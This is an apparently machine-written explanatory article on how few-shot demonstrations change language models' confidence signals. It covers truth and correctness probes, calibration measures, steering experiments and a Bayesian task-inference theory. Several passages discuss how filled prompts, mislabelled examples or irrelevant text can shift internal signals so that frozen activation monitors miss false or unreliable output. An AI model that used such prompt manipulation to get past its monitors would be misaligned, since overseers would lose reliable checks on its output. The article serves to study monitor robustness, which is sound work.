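# How examples in the prompt change a language model's internal signals of confidence

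## Demonstrations and the signals of a model's confidence

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Users can change how it behaves without retraining it by putting a few worked examples before the question, because the model tends to answer in the same manner. Researchers call each worked example (an input with its answer) a demonstration, and a prompt with k of them a k-shot prompt. They call the adaptation in-context learning because it doesn't change the network's weights, the numbers set during training.

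Demonstrations change a model's answers, but it is less clear whether they also change the internal signals that track whether an answer is true or likely to be right. This matters to developers because they want to run activation monitors, which are small detectors that read a deployed model's internal state and flag false, risky or unreliable output. A monitor that works on a bare question could fail when someone fills the prompt with examples, whether or not they mean to defeat it.

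Here is one question in three versions.

| Version | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | The Nile flows through Africa. Answer: |
| Two correct demonstrations | Copper conducts electricity. Answer: true. Whales are fish. Answer: false. The Nile flows through Africa. Answer: |
| Two mislabelled demonstrations | Copper conducts electricity. Answer: false. Whales are fish. Answer: true. The Nile flows through Africa. Answer: |

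A capable model will very probably continue the first two with "true", but it may continue the third with "false". The answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the network still represents the Nile statement as true and only the last step, the choice of word, follows the examples, or whether the internal signal has also changed. The kind of mislabelling matters too. To follow a consistent swap on a statement it has not seen before, a network has to work out the right label and give the other one, so something inside it must still separate true from false. When labels are wrong at random, there is no such rule to follow.

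### Reading the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a vector for each one. This vector, called the residual stream, is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer of the network (Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62) computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. A demonstration about copper can affect the vector at the final "Answer:" only through attention. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

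The logit lens applies that same output step to the vector at a middle layer. This shows which answer the network would give if it stopped there, and so at which layer a mislabelled demonstration starts to push the prediction toward a wrong answer. But the lens detects only the information that the unembedding uses, and a vector of several thousand numbers can hold much more.

A probe looks for the rest. It is a small classifier that researchers train on stored activations with known labels, such as true and false. The linear version computes

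p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the residual-stream vector, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. If the labels are true and false, w is the truth direction, and the score increases the further h lies along it.

Suppose the vector h had only two numbers, the logit for "true" followed by the logit for "false", and training had produced a truth probe with w = (1.5, 0) and b = −1. With no demonstrations, h = (2.0, 0.5). The probe's score is sigmoid(1.5 × 2.0 − 1) = sigmoid(2) = 0.88, and the lens gives "true" a probability of sigmoid(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.82. Mislabelled demonstrations could then have either of two effects.

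| Invented case | h | Probe's score for "true" | Lens probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | (2.0, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Mislabelled: only the answer moves | (1.8, 3.0) | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Mislabelled: the signal moves too | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The model answers "false" in both of the lower rows, and only the probe tells them apart.

Even the last row is ambiguous, because it concerns a frozen probe, which is trained in one context and applied unchanged in another. Its low score may mean that the network no longer separates true from false, or that it now does so along a direction that the old w misses. A refitted probe, trained on activations from the new context, can distinguish these cases. If it succeeds where the frozen probe fails, the information is still there but has moved. That result is encouraging for research, but a monitor is normally a frozen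 probe and would still miss the information.

### Ranking and calibration

Comparing such signals requires more than one measure. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a detector scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value well below 0.5 is called an inversion and means the detector usually ranks wrong answers above right ones.

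A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both measures.

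Five invented predictions show how far these can come apart.

| Answer | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Detector A gives every correct answer a higher confidence than every wrong one, and a cut-off at 0.96 would catch every error. But it is very poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 0.95 and only 40% of the answers are right. Detector B assigns the base rate to every answer, so it can't identify errors, but it scores better than A on both ECE and Brier score. A is easier to fix, since rescaling its confidences without changing their order would correct its calibration. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant chosen on separate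 data.

Real models show the same effect. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared signals on 842 questions put to models of the Qwen2.5 family. The models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 after recalibration, against 0.070 for a measure based on agreement among ten sampled answers. The agreement measure nonetheless had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171) and twice the resolution, the component of the Brier score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate, much as detector B does. A change in calibration error alone therefore reveals little about how demonstrations affect a confidence signal. Rescaling can correct the scores if the examples pushed them all up or down together, but not if the examples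 scrambled their ranking.

### Four things called confidence

Output confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer tokens, such as the 0.82 for "true" above. A related measure is computed by asking the model whether a given answer is true and taking P(True)/(P(True) + P(False)) from the next-token probabilities. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula. Output confidence takes little compute and reflects what the model is about to write, but it mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. After swapped demonstrations, a high probability for "false" may reflect only how strongly the model is following the pattern in the examples.

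Many commercial systems do not expose token probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase. This stated confidence depends heavily on the format of the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, all below the threshold of 0.60 that the team had set in advance. In the numeric format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies stated 90 or more, but in over a quarter of those cases the same model passed on the question when the scoring rule penalized errors. If format matters this much, researchers who find that demonstrations affect stated confidence need to check the effect across formats before they interpret it as a change in the model's certainty.

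A correctness probe uses a model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is or will be right. Such probes usually beat the model's stated confidence. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained them on five open models and read the activations after each model had answered. The probes' ECE was lower than that of stated confidence by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics, and their AUROC was higher by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07. On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. The comparison slightly favours probes, since only they learned from answers labelled right or wrong.

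The results also depend on when the probe is applied. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the prompt alone, before the model had written anything. The probes could often predict whether the model would decline to answer, but not whether its multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Kale did get a usable signal before the answer, possibly because the activations were taken after the model had been asked to estimate its own chances. A simpler explanation for some early signals is the wording of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict disagreement between sampled answers, and in nine of eleven factual settings a word-frequency classifier did as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative.

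The fourth signal, a truth probe's score, concerns a statement or a supplied answer, whoever wrote it. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fed 11 models questions paired with right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and trained probes on the last token. They call the property "correctness", but the models did not write the answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. Measuring an activation's distance to the average for right answers and the average for wrong ones did about as well as a trained probe. The probes far outperformed output-based measures on misconceptions, because models give popular errors high probability, but only matched them on standard questions. They also transferred poorly. A probe trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on another, and joint training on several datasets raised this to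 0.73–0.91.

Other work also casts doubt on the idea of a single truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models are more likely to have one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction depends on the layer and on whether the prompt asks for a judgement of correctness. Instructions and demonstrations are both context, so the second result suggests that a frozen truth probe could become less accurate when the prompt changes.

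Confusing the two kinds of probe leads to mistakes. Suppose the swapped demonstrations make the model answer "false" to the Nile statement. A good truth probe and a good correctness probe should then give different scores, and both would be right. The truth probe, applied to the statement, should give a high score because the Nile does flow through Africa, while the correctness probe, applied to the model's answer, should give a low score because the answer is wrong.

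Stated confidence and correctness also correspond to different directions in a model's activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one linear probe to a model's accuracy and another to its stated confidence. The cosine between the two weight vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They then derived a direction for each signal by comparing average activations on high and low cases. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26. When it asked the model to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so changing the prompt was enough to turn a weak agreement between the two signals into a strong opposition.

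### Where stated confidence comes from

A model could work out its confidence when asked for it, or form an assessment while processing the answer and retrieve it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two accounts, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt shows the model a question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break, instructions with ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" with a colon. The model cannot attend to later text, so the vector at the line break cannot contain anything about the coming request. If that vector still controls the rating, the model formed its assessment before the request.

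The team intervened on the vector in several ways, including activation steering. They subtracted the average activation on 25 low-confidence trials from the average on 25 high-confidence trials and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon worked at later layers, 30–35, while steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

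In a second test, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which drove the rating to the lowest class, and then restored the original vector at a single position. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. A third test indicates that the line break stores more than the answer's content. They moved its vector from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, leaving the question and answer unchanged. This lowered the rating more than a swap between two high-confidence trials did.

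Kumaran and colleagues traced how the model's assessment of its answer reaches the colon by cutting attention links one at a time in a shorter prompt. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, peaking at layers 22–28. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, at layers 30–36. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control cut. So the assessment passes from the answer's tokens to the line break and then to the colon. In the longer prompt, cutting the direct link from line break to colon had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens in between.

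The stored assessment contains much more than token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38% at the best layer. The main pattern also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. In Magistral, however, averaging out the line-break vector caused no disruption, apparently because the reasoning text held the same information. All the recoveries and disruptions at the line break were partial, so the line break is one of several places where the assessment is stored.

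None of these prompts contained demonstrations, and the team did not test whether telling a model to respond confidently changes the stored assessment or its later readout. Demonstrations can also affect either one. They come before the answer, so attention can carry their influence into the assessment at the line break. They can also act at the colon, where the model turns the assessment into a word or number. In that case, the stated confidence would change but the assessment would not.

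### Confidence that drives behaviour

Language models seem to use these signals to decide whether to answer a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave several models four-option questions, first without and then with a fifth option to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. Its output confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. In a further round, the prompt told the models to abstain below a given level of confidence. GPT-4o's decisions then depended about equally on its first-round confidence and the instructed threshold.

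To test causation, the team steered Gemma 3 27B along a confidence direction. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical breakdown, a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the real answers accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and a change in the rule that maps confidence to a choice accounted for 26.2%.

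Those figures are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. The steering vector came from trials that differed in the margin between the best answer's probability and the abstain option's probability, so adding it pushes against abstention almost by construction. The 67.1% share has a similar weakness because part of the explanation is the abstain option's probability, which is very close to the outcome being explained. The predictions from the first round do not have this problem. As further evidence, stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after accounting for output confidence, although it was worse than output confidence at predicting whether the answer was right.

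The stored assessment also plays a part in catching errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were correct. A probe at the line break predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities). The probe also predicted which revised answers would be right, though more weakly (0.614), while stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance.

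Predicting what a model will do is still different from predicting whether it is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions, rate their confidence and later decide whether to stand by each answer or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. In Gemma 4 31B, probes placed just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with only 0.66, and the two probe directions were almost exactly orthogonal. Demonstrations that made a model readier to stand by its answers could therefore raise its stated confidence without changing how often it is right, and a monitor trained on the stronger signal, the one that predicts the decision, would detect the greater readiness.

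## Output evidence: answers, probabilities and stated confidence

Anyone who writes a few-shot prompt chooses the examples, their labels, their order and how many to include. Researchers have varied all four and measured how a model's answers change, but fewer have also measured its confidence.

### Labels

The best-known experiment suggests that correct labels hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) to GPT-3 (175 billion). They ran each model in two ways, so the paper counts 12 models. The direct method picks the label with the highest probability given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. The tests covered 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice ones, but the two largest models ran on only six of these 26. Each prompt contained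 either no demonstrations, 16 with correct labels or 16 with random labels.

Most models scored 0 to 5 points lower with random labels than with correct ones. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Random labels are a mild test, because with two classes about half of them are right. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations. On multiple choice, it kept 97% of the gain from demonstrations.

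Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered scores by 3–16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered the direct models' scores by 5–16 points. So the demonstrations seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were available. One weakness of the classification results is that several of the direct models, including GPT-J, did no better than chance on many datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much.

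Larger models were more sensitive to flipped labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the true labels. When every label is flipped, a model with 90% accuracy stays at 90% if it ignores the flip and falls to 10% if it follows the flip perfectly. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, averaged over the tasks. Small models barely changed. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to the level of guessing.

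A model's training, as well as its size, affects whether it follows flipped labels. When every label in the prompt was flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version, which had further training on tasks phrased as instructions, never scored below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training data contained none. A model may therefore keep giving the true label because of how it was trained, so this behavior is poor evidence of how firmly it represents the facts.

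More recently, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight small models, with 1–12 billion weights, and concluded, contrary to earlier work, that they cannot learn swapped labels. With eight correct demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified the sentiment of film reviews in the SST-2 dataset with 92.5% accuracy. With the labels swapped in all eight, its accuracy fell to 47.4%, so about half its answers followed the swap. The paper's main result, an "override rate" of exactly zero, adds no evidence, because the metric counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, which is impossible.

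Eight demonstrations may be too few for a model to learn swapped labels. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, used Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, to separate adverts for illegal goods and services from harmless text. When they swapped the labels "illicit" and "benign", Mistral did badly with fewer than 16 demonstrations, but with 32 or more it applied the swapped labels about as well as the normal ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also found that every model it tested, including two with little more than a billion weights, learned swapped labels as demonstrations were added. The small models in the 2023 experiment had 32 demonstrations on two-class tasks and still did not follow the swapped labels, so newer training methods have probably helped too.

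Current frontier models also follow false examples, at least when the examples share a consistent rule. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,500 questions built from 700 false theories in fields such as physics, history and statistics. Each prompt contains examples worked out under a false theory, then a question whose expected answer follows the real rule. Among answers that matched either the real or the false rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the real rule 55.1% of the time. The other five frontier models ranged from 44.8% (Kimi K3) down to 13.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash). In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, going from 0.6 to 14 billion weights raised accuracy on an ordinary test of in-context learning from 44.9% to 72.3%, but the share of answers following the real rule fell from 27.6% to 24.1%.

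Removing the examples raised the Qwen3 models' share of real answers by 29.8 points, while removing the written statement of the theory raised it by only 7.5 points. But these prompts only hint that the theory is false, for example by presenting it as someone's personal theory. Even for a model that can give the real answer, applying the theory could be a reasonable interpretation of what the user wants, and the benchmark would count that as an error.

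The effect of a wrong label also depends on whether the model could do the task without the examples. Most models can already tell whether a film review is positive, so the labels add little information. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) reports that one corrupted example is enough to lower performance substantially when the model has to infer an unfamiliar rule from the examples.

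### Choice

Examples in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy even when their labels are correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes experiments that altered the example inputs but kept every label correct. On SST-2, this consistently lowered accuracy across model families and sizes, sometimes below the accuracy with no examples. The paper's proposed explanation is a mismatch between the style of the examples and that of the question.

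Examples that resemble the question usually help. Wu and colleagues compared random selection with two retrieval methods, one based on shared words and the other on similar meaning. Retrieval did better at almost every prompt length. Its advantage was largest with eight or fewer examples, where random selection gave erratic results. With 32 examples, the gap had narrowed in the two-class task but persisted in the 13-class task.

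It is less clear what a model gets from similar examples. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories and measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses. For Mistral-7B, adding the most similar examples to the written category definitions raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on reports of political violence and from 0.40 to 0.55 on party manifestos. Random examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons.

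Predicting the most common label among the same retrieved examples, without a language model, achieved 74–93% of the improvement on the two tasks with large gains. The model could therefore have got most of its benefit by copying the labels of similar texts. Swapping two labels on otherwise identical examples also redirected its predictions, and written definitions reduced this influence but didn't remove it. If a model copies labels, a high probability for its answer may reflect agreement among the examples more than any judgement about the text.

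### Order

The same examples can give different results in a different order, as Lu and colleagues reported in 2022. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues described a majority-label bias, towards the label that appears most often in the examples, and a recency bias, towards labels near the end.

Wu and colleagues tested how much the order of demonstrations still affects Mistral by shuffling fixed sets of them and recording the standard deviation of F1. On the two-class task, it was 0.031 with four demonstrations and 0.048 with eight, then fell to 0.015 with 16 and 0.006 with 64. With 13 classes it changed much less, from about 0.018 with 4–16 demonstrations to 0.013 with 32 and 0.016 with 64. Adding demonstrations therefore reduced the effect of order mainly on the easier, two-class task.

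Even on the easier task, grouping the examples by class noticeably reduced accuracy at 32 or more demonstrations. The label nearest the question had a disproportionate influence. Ending with illicit examples produced many more false alarms, while ending with benign ones reduced false alarms but risked missing illicit text.

These results are compatible because random shuffles almost never produce a grouped order. With 32 examples of each of two classes, the labels can be arranged in about 1.8 × 10^18 ways, and only two of them keep each class together. A small spread across random shuffles therefore shows that accidental orderings are mostly harmless, but a deliberately chosen ordering may not be.

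A bias towards one label affects confidence. The score gap g is the logit for "true" minus the logit for "false", so the probability of "true" is sigmoid(g). A run of "true" examples just before the question might add 1 to every gap. The table shows the effect of this shift on three invented statements.

| Gap before | Answer and confidence before | Gap after | Answer and confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
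| 2.0 | true, 0.88 | 3.0 | true, 0.95 |
| −0.5 | false, 0.62 | 0.5 | true, 0.62 |
| −3.0 | false, 0.95 | −2.0 | false, 0.88 |

The shift does not change how the statements rank by probability of being true, so an AUROC computed from that probability would stay the same. But the answer to the middle statement flips with no change in its confidence, and the most confident answer switches from one of the other two statements to the other. The shift would therefore affect a detector that uses confidence in the chosen answer.

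### Number

More demonstrations generally improve accuracy, but calibration does not improve along with it. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Hanlin Zhang, Yi-Fan Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA models with 7 to 30 billion weights, along with later and fine-tuned versions, on text classification and reasoning. They measured output confidence with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 demonstrations and repeated each experiment ten times. They report that calibration gets worse over the first few examples and then recovers, though the results for the largest model are less uniform. This table gives that model's expected calibration error on six of the eight datasets.

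| Dataset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| CB (inference) | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.216 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| OpenBook QA (science) | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.191 |
| Commonsense QA | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.283 | 0.289 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Strategy QA (reasoning) | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.152 |

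The first example raised calibration error on six of the eight datasets and improved calibration on the other two, AGNews and Strategy QA. Of the six, only SST-2 returned to its starting level, so it fits the summary well. CB and OpenBook QA recovered only partly, and Commonsense QA hardly recovered at all.

The low initial calibration errors can also be misleading. With no demonstrations, the model answered only 36% of the Commonsense QA questions correctly, and its calibration error was low because its confidence was low too. With eight demonstrations, its accuracy was 65%, but its calibration was much worse. The eight-demonstration prompt is still better for most purposes, though the model's probabilities need correcting.

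A higher calibration error does not always mean overconfidence. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 93% and the calibration error was 0.163. Overconfidence can add no more to that error than the share of wrong answers, 0.07, so at least 0.09 must have come from confidence that was too low. On the reasoning tasks, the problem was overconfidence, and the share of wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence rose with model size and with the number of examples. A monitor that lowered every confidence score whenever it found demonstrations in the prompt would make calibration worse in the SST-2 case.

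Much of the benefit comes from using different examples, and a longer prompt alone did not produce it. On SST-2, eight different examples gave LLaMA-7B an accuracy of 95.4% and a calibration error of 0.064. Two ways of filling the prompt with one repeated example gave accuracies of 82.0% and 60.7%, with calibration errors of 0.111 and 0.219 respectively.

They also tried to correct the probabilities afterwards. For LLaMA-2-7B on SST-2 with one demonstration, temperature scaling reduced the error only from 0.223 to 0.197. A more flexible method, which fits a correction, sorts the results into bins and reports each bin's average, reduced it to 0.007. When they fitted that correction on prompts without demonstrations and applied it to the one-shot prompt, the error was 0.062. This is still a large improvement over the uncorrected probabilities, but the increase from 0.007 shows that a correction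 fitted in one context can lose accuracy in another, as a frozen probe can.

All these models date from 2023, and the longest prompts had eight demonstrations, so the curve may differ for current models and longer prompts.

### Stated confidence

Demonstrations affect stated confidence most directly when they contain confidence scores. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Hefan Zhang, Bingquan Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models examples with confidence ratings, then asked them to answer a question and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. On three tasks and three model families, the choice of example ratings changed both accuracy and the link between stated and output confidence. When two examples had the same rating, the models' own ratings bunched together. A very high rating in the examples pushed the models' ratings towards 8–10. Close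 but different example ratings, such as 5 and 6, preserved the most information about which answers the model favoured more strongly.

The ratings were not very informative to begin with, as the correlation between stated and output confidence on individual questions averaged only 0.135 across 30 models. Asking for a rating also slightly changed the output probabilities. In base models, which have had no instruction tuning, average output confidence was 0.617 without the request and 0.569 or 0.596 with it, depending on the wording. Accuracy did not change significantly.

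Next the team added short remarks before the examples and averaged the results over eight tasks and three models. The remarks were critical, approving ("You are a genius") or irrelevant ("Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy").

| Added text | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with output confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
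| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report the softmax probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Flattery, criticism and nonsense all raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with output confidence, and these changes were statistically significant. The instruction to report the softmax probabilities made no significant difference. The increases in stated confidence were small, at most 0.4 on a ten-point scale, but the loss of correlation was large. Part of the effect seems to come from putting any extra text before the task, since criticism and nonsense raised the ratings about as much as flattery did.

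An experiment with much longer additions supports this. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) had Qwen3-32B reason through problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. They cut the last 64 tokens from each piece of reasoning and asked the model how confident it was. They then put the same reasoning into prompts with irrelevant material in front, either passages from Shakespeare's plays or earlier turns of a conversation about other problems. The table shows how often the model chose the highest confidence level.

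| Prompt that produced the reasoning | Rated with nothing added | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Long irrelevant text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| Earlier conversation | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Within each row the problem and the reasoning are identical, so the added text alone raised the rating. The last column is the closest to few-shot prompting, since the prompt included other problems, with answers, before the one the model had to rate.

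The model also stopped sooner. When the team had it continue from nearly finished reasoning, it ended within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with nothing added and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare added. It wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe" less often with the added text. On harder olympiad problems, long irrelevant text lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 9.8 points in all five models the team tested, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, so the higher confidence was not a sign of better work.

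Irrelevant text can change a model's accuracy on individual questions even when its average accuracy barely changes. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Yanzhe Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. The overall accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.5 changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of them. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, its chance of being right fell by an average of 10 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, after a correction for sampling noise. Gains on other questions cancelled these losses. Mistral Large 3 lost 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

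The affected questions differed between models. A model's uncertainty without the added text weakly predicted how much an answer would change (rank correlation 0.21), but barely predicted whether it would get better or worse.

Small average effects of demonstrations are hard to interpret. If random labels lower accuracy by two points, they could have only made some right answers wrong, or they could have changed many answers in both directions. To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of extra text, an experiment needs to include a control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length and compare answers question by question.

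### Changed knowledge or a changed task

Suppose a model assigns "true" a probability of 0.90 for the statement about the Nile, and only 0.34 after several mislabelled demonstrations. One explanation is that the examples changed its assessment of the statement. Another is that it still considers the statement 90% likely to be true, but now considers it 70% likely that the user wants the labels swapped. It would then answer "true" in two cases: if the statement is true and the labels are normal, or if the statement is false and the labels are swapped. The total probability is

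0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34.

A model that had reversed all its beliefs would give the same answers as one that had reversed all its labels, so testing more statements can't distinguish the two explanations. Mishra and colleagues make the same point about their own measurements, which identify the labelling scheme that a prediction matches but not the source of the prediction.

Stated confidence is no easier to interpret. A follow-up question in plain language, such as whether the Nile is in Africa, would give some evidence, but it is a new prompt and might itself change how the model understands the task. Researchers have to look inside the network to distinguish the two explanations.

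## Theory: demonstrations as evidence about the task

The calculation about the Nile used an assumed 70% chance that the user wanted swapped labels. According to one theory of in-context learning, the model uses the demonstrations as evidence about which task it has been given, then answers as that task requires. A probability like 70% could come from this inference.

### Inferring a hidden task

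Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the text that a model learns from. A document usually has some hidden property that holds throughout, such as being a biography, and a model that predicts the next word well has to work out this property from the words so far. A few-shot prompt looks unlike an ordinary document, but its examples also have something in common, for instance that a nationality follows each name. The model can therefore reuse what it learned in training. If we call the hidden property a task, the formula is

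p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt),

where the sum covers every task the model considers possible. Bayes' rule supplies the last factor:

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(task) × p(prompt | task).

The prior p(task) reflects how common the task was in training, and the likelihood p(prompt | task) measures how well the task predicts the examples.

Xie and colleagues proved that such a predictor reaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows without limit, but their proof requires strong assumptions. The training text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that move between unseen states and emit a token from each. The network must have learned that mixture perfectly, and the mixture must include the true task. Each example must also separate the true task from every other task in the mixture by more than the error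 caused by joining unrelated examples. The weight of each of these other tasks then shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of examples.

Small transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network) learned in context after training on artificial text of this kind. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language, so the theory is a hypothesis for real language models.

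### A worked example

Suppose only two tasks are possible: "answer truthfully", with a prior of 0.99, and "answer with swapped labels", with a prior of 0.01. Each mislabelled demonstration is three times as likely under the second task as under the first, so after n of them the odds in favour of the swapped-label task are 3^n to 99. Suppose also the model is 90% sure that the Nile flows through Africa.

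| Mislabelled demonstrations | Odds of swapping | Probability of swapping | Belief that the statement is true | Probability of answering "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 6,561 to 99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

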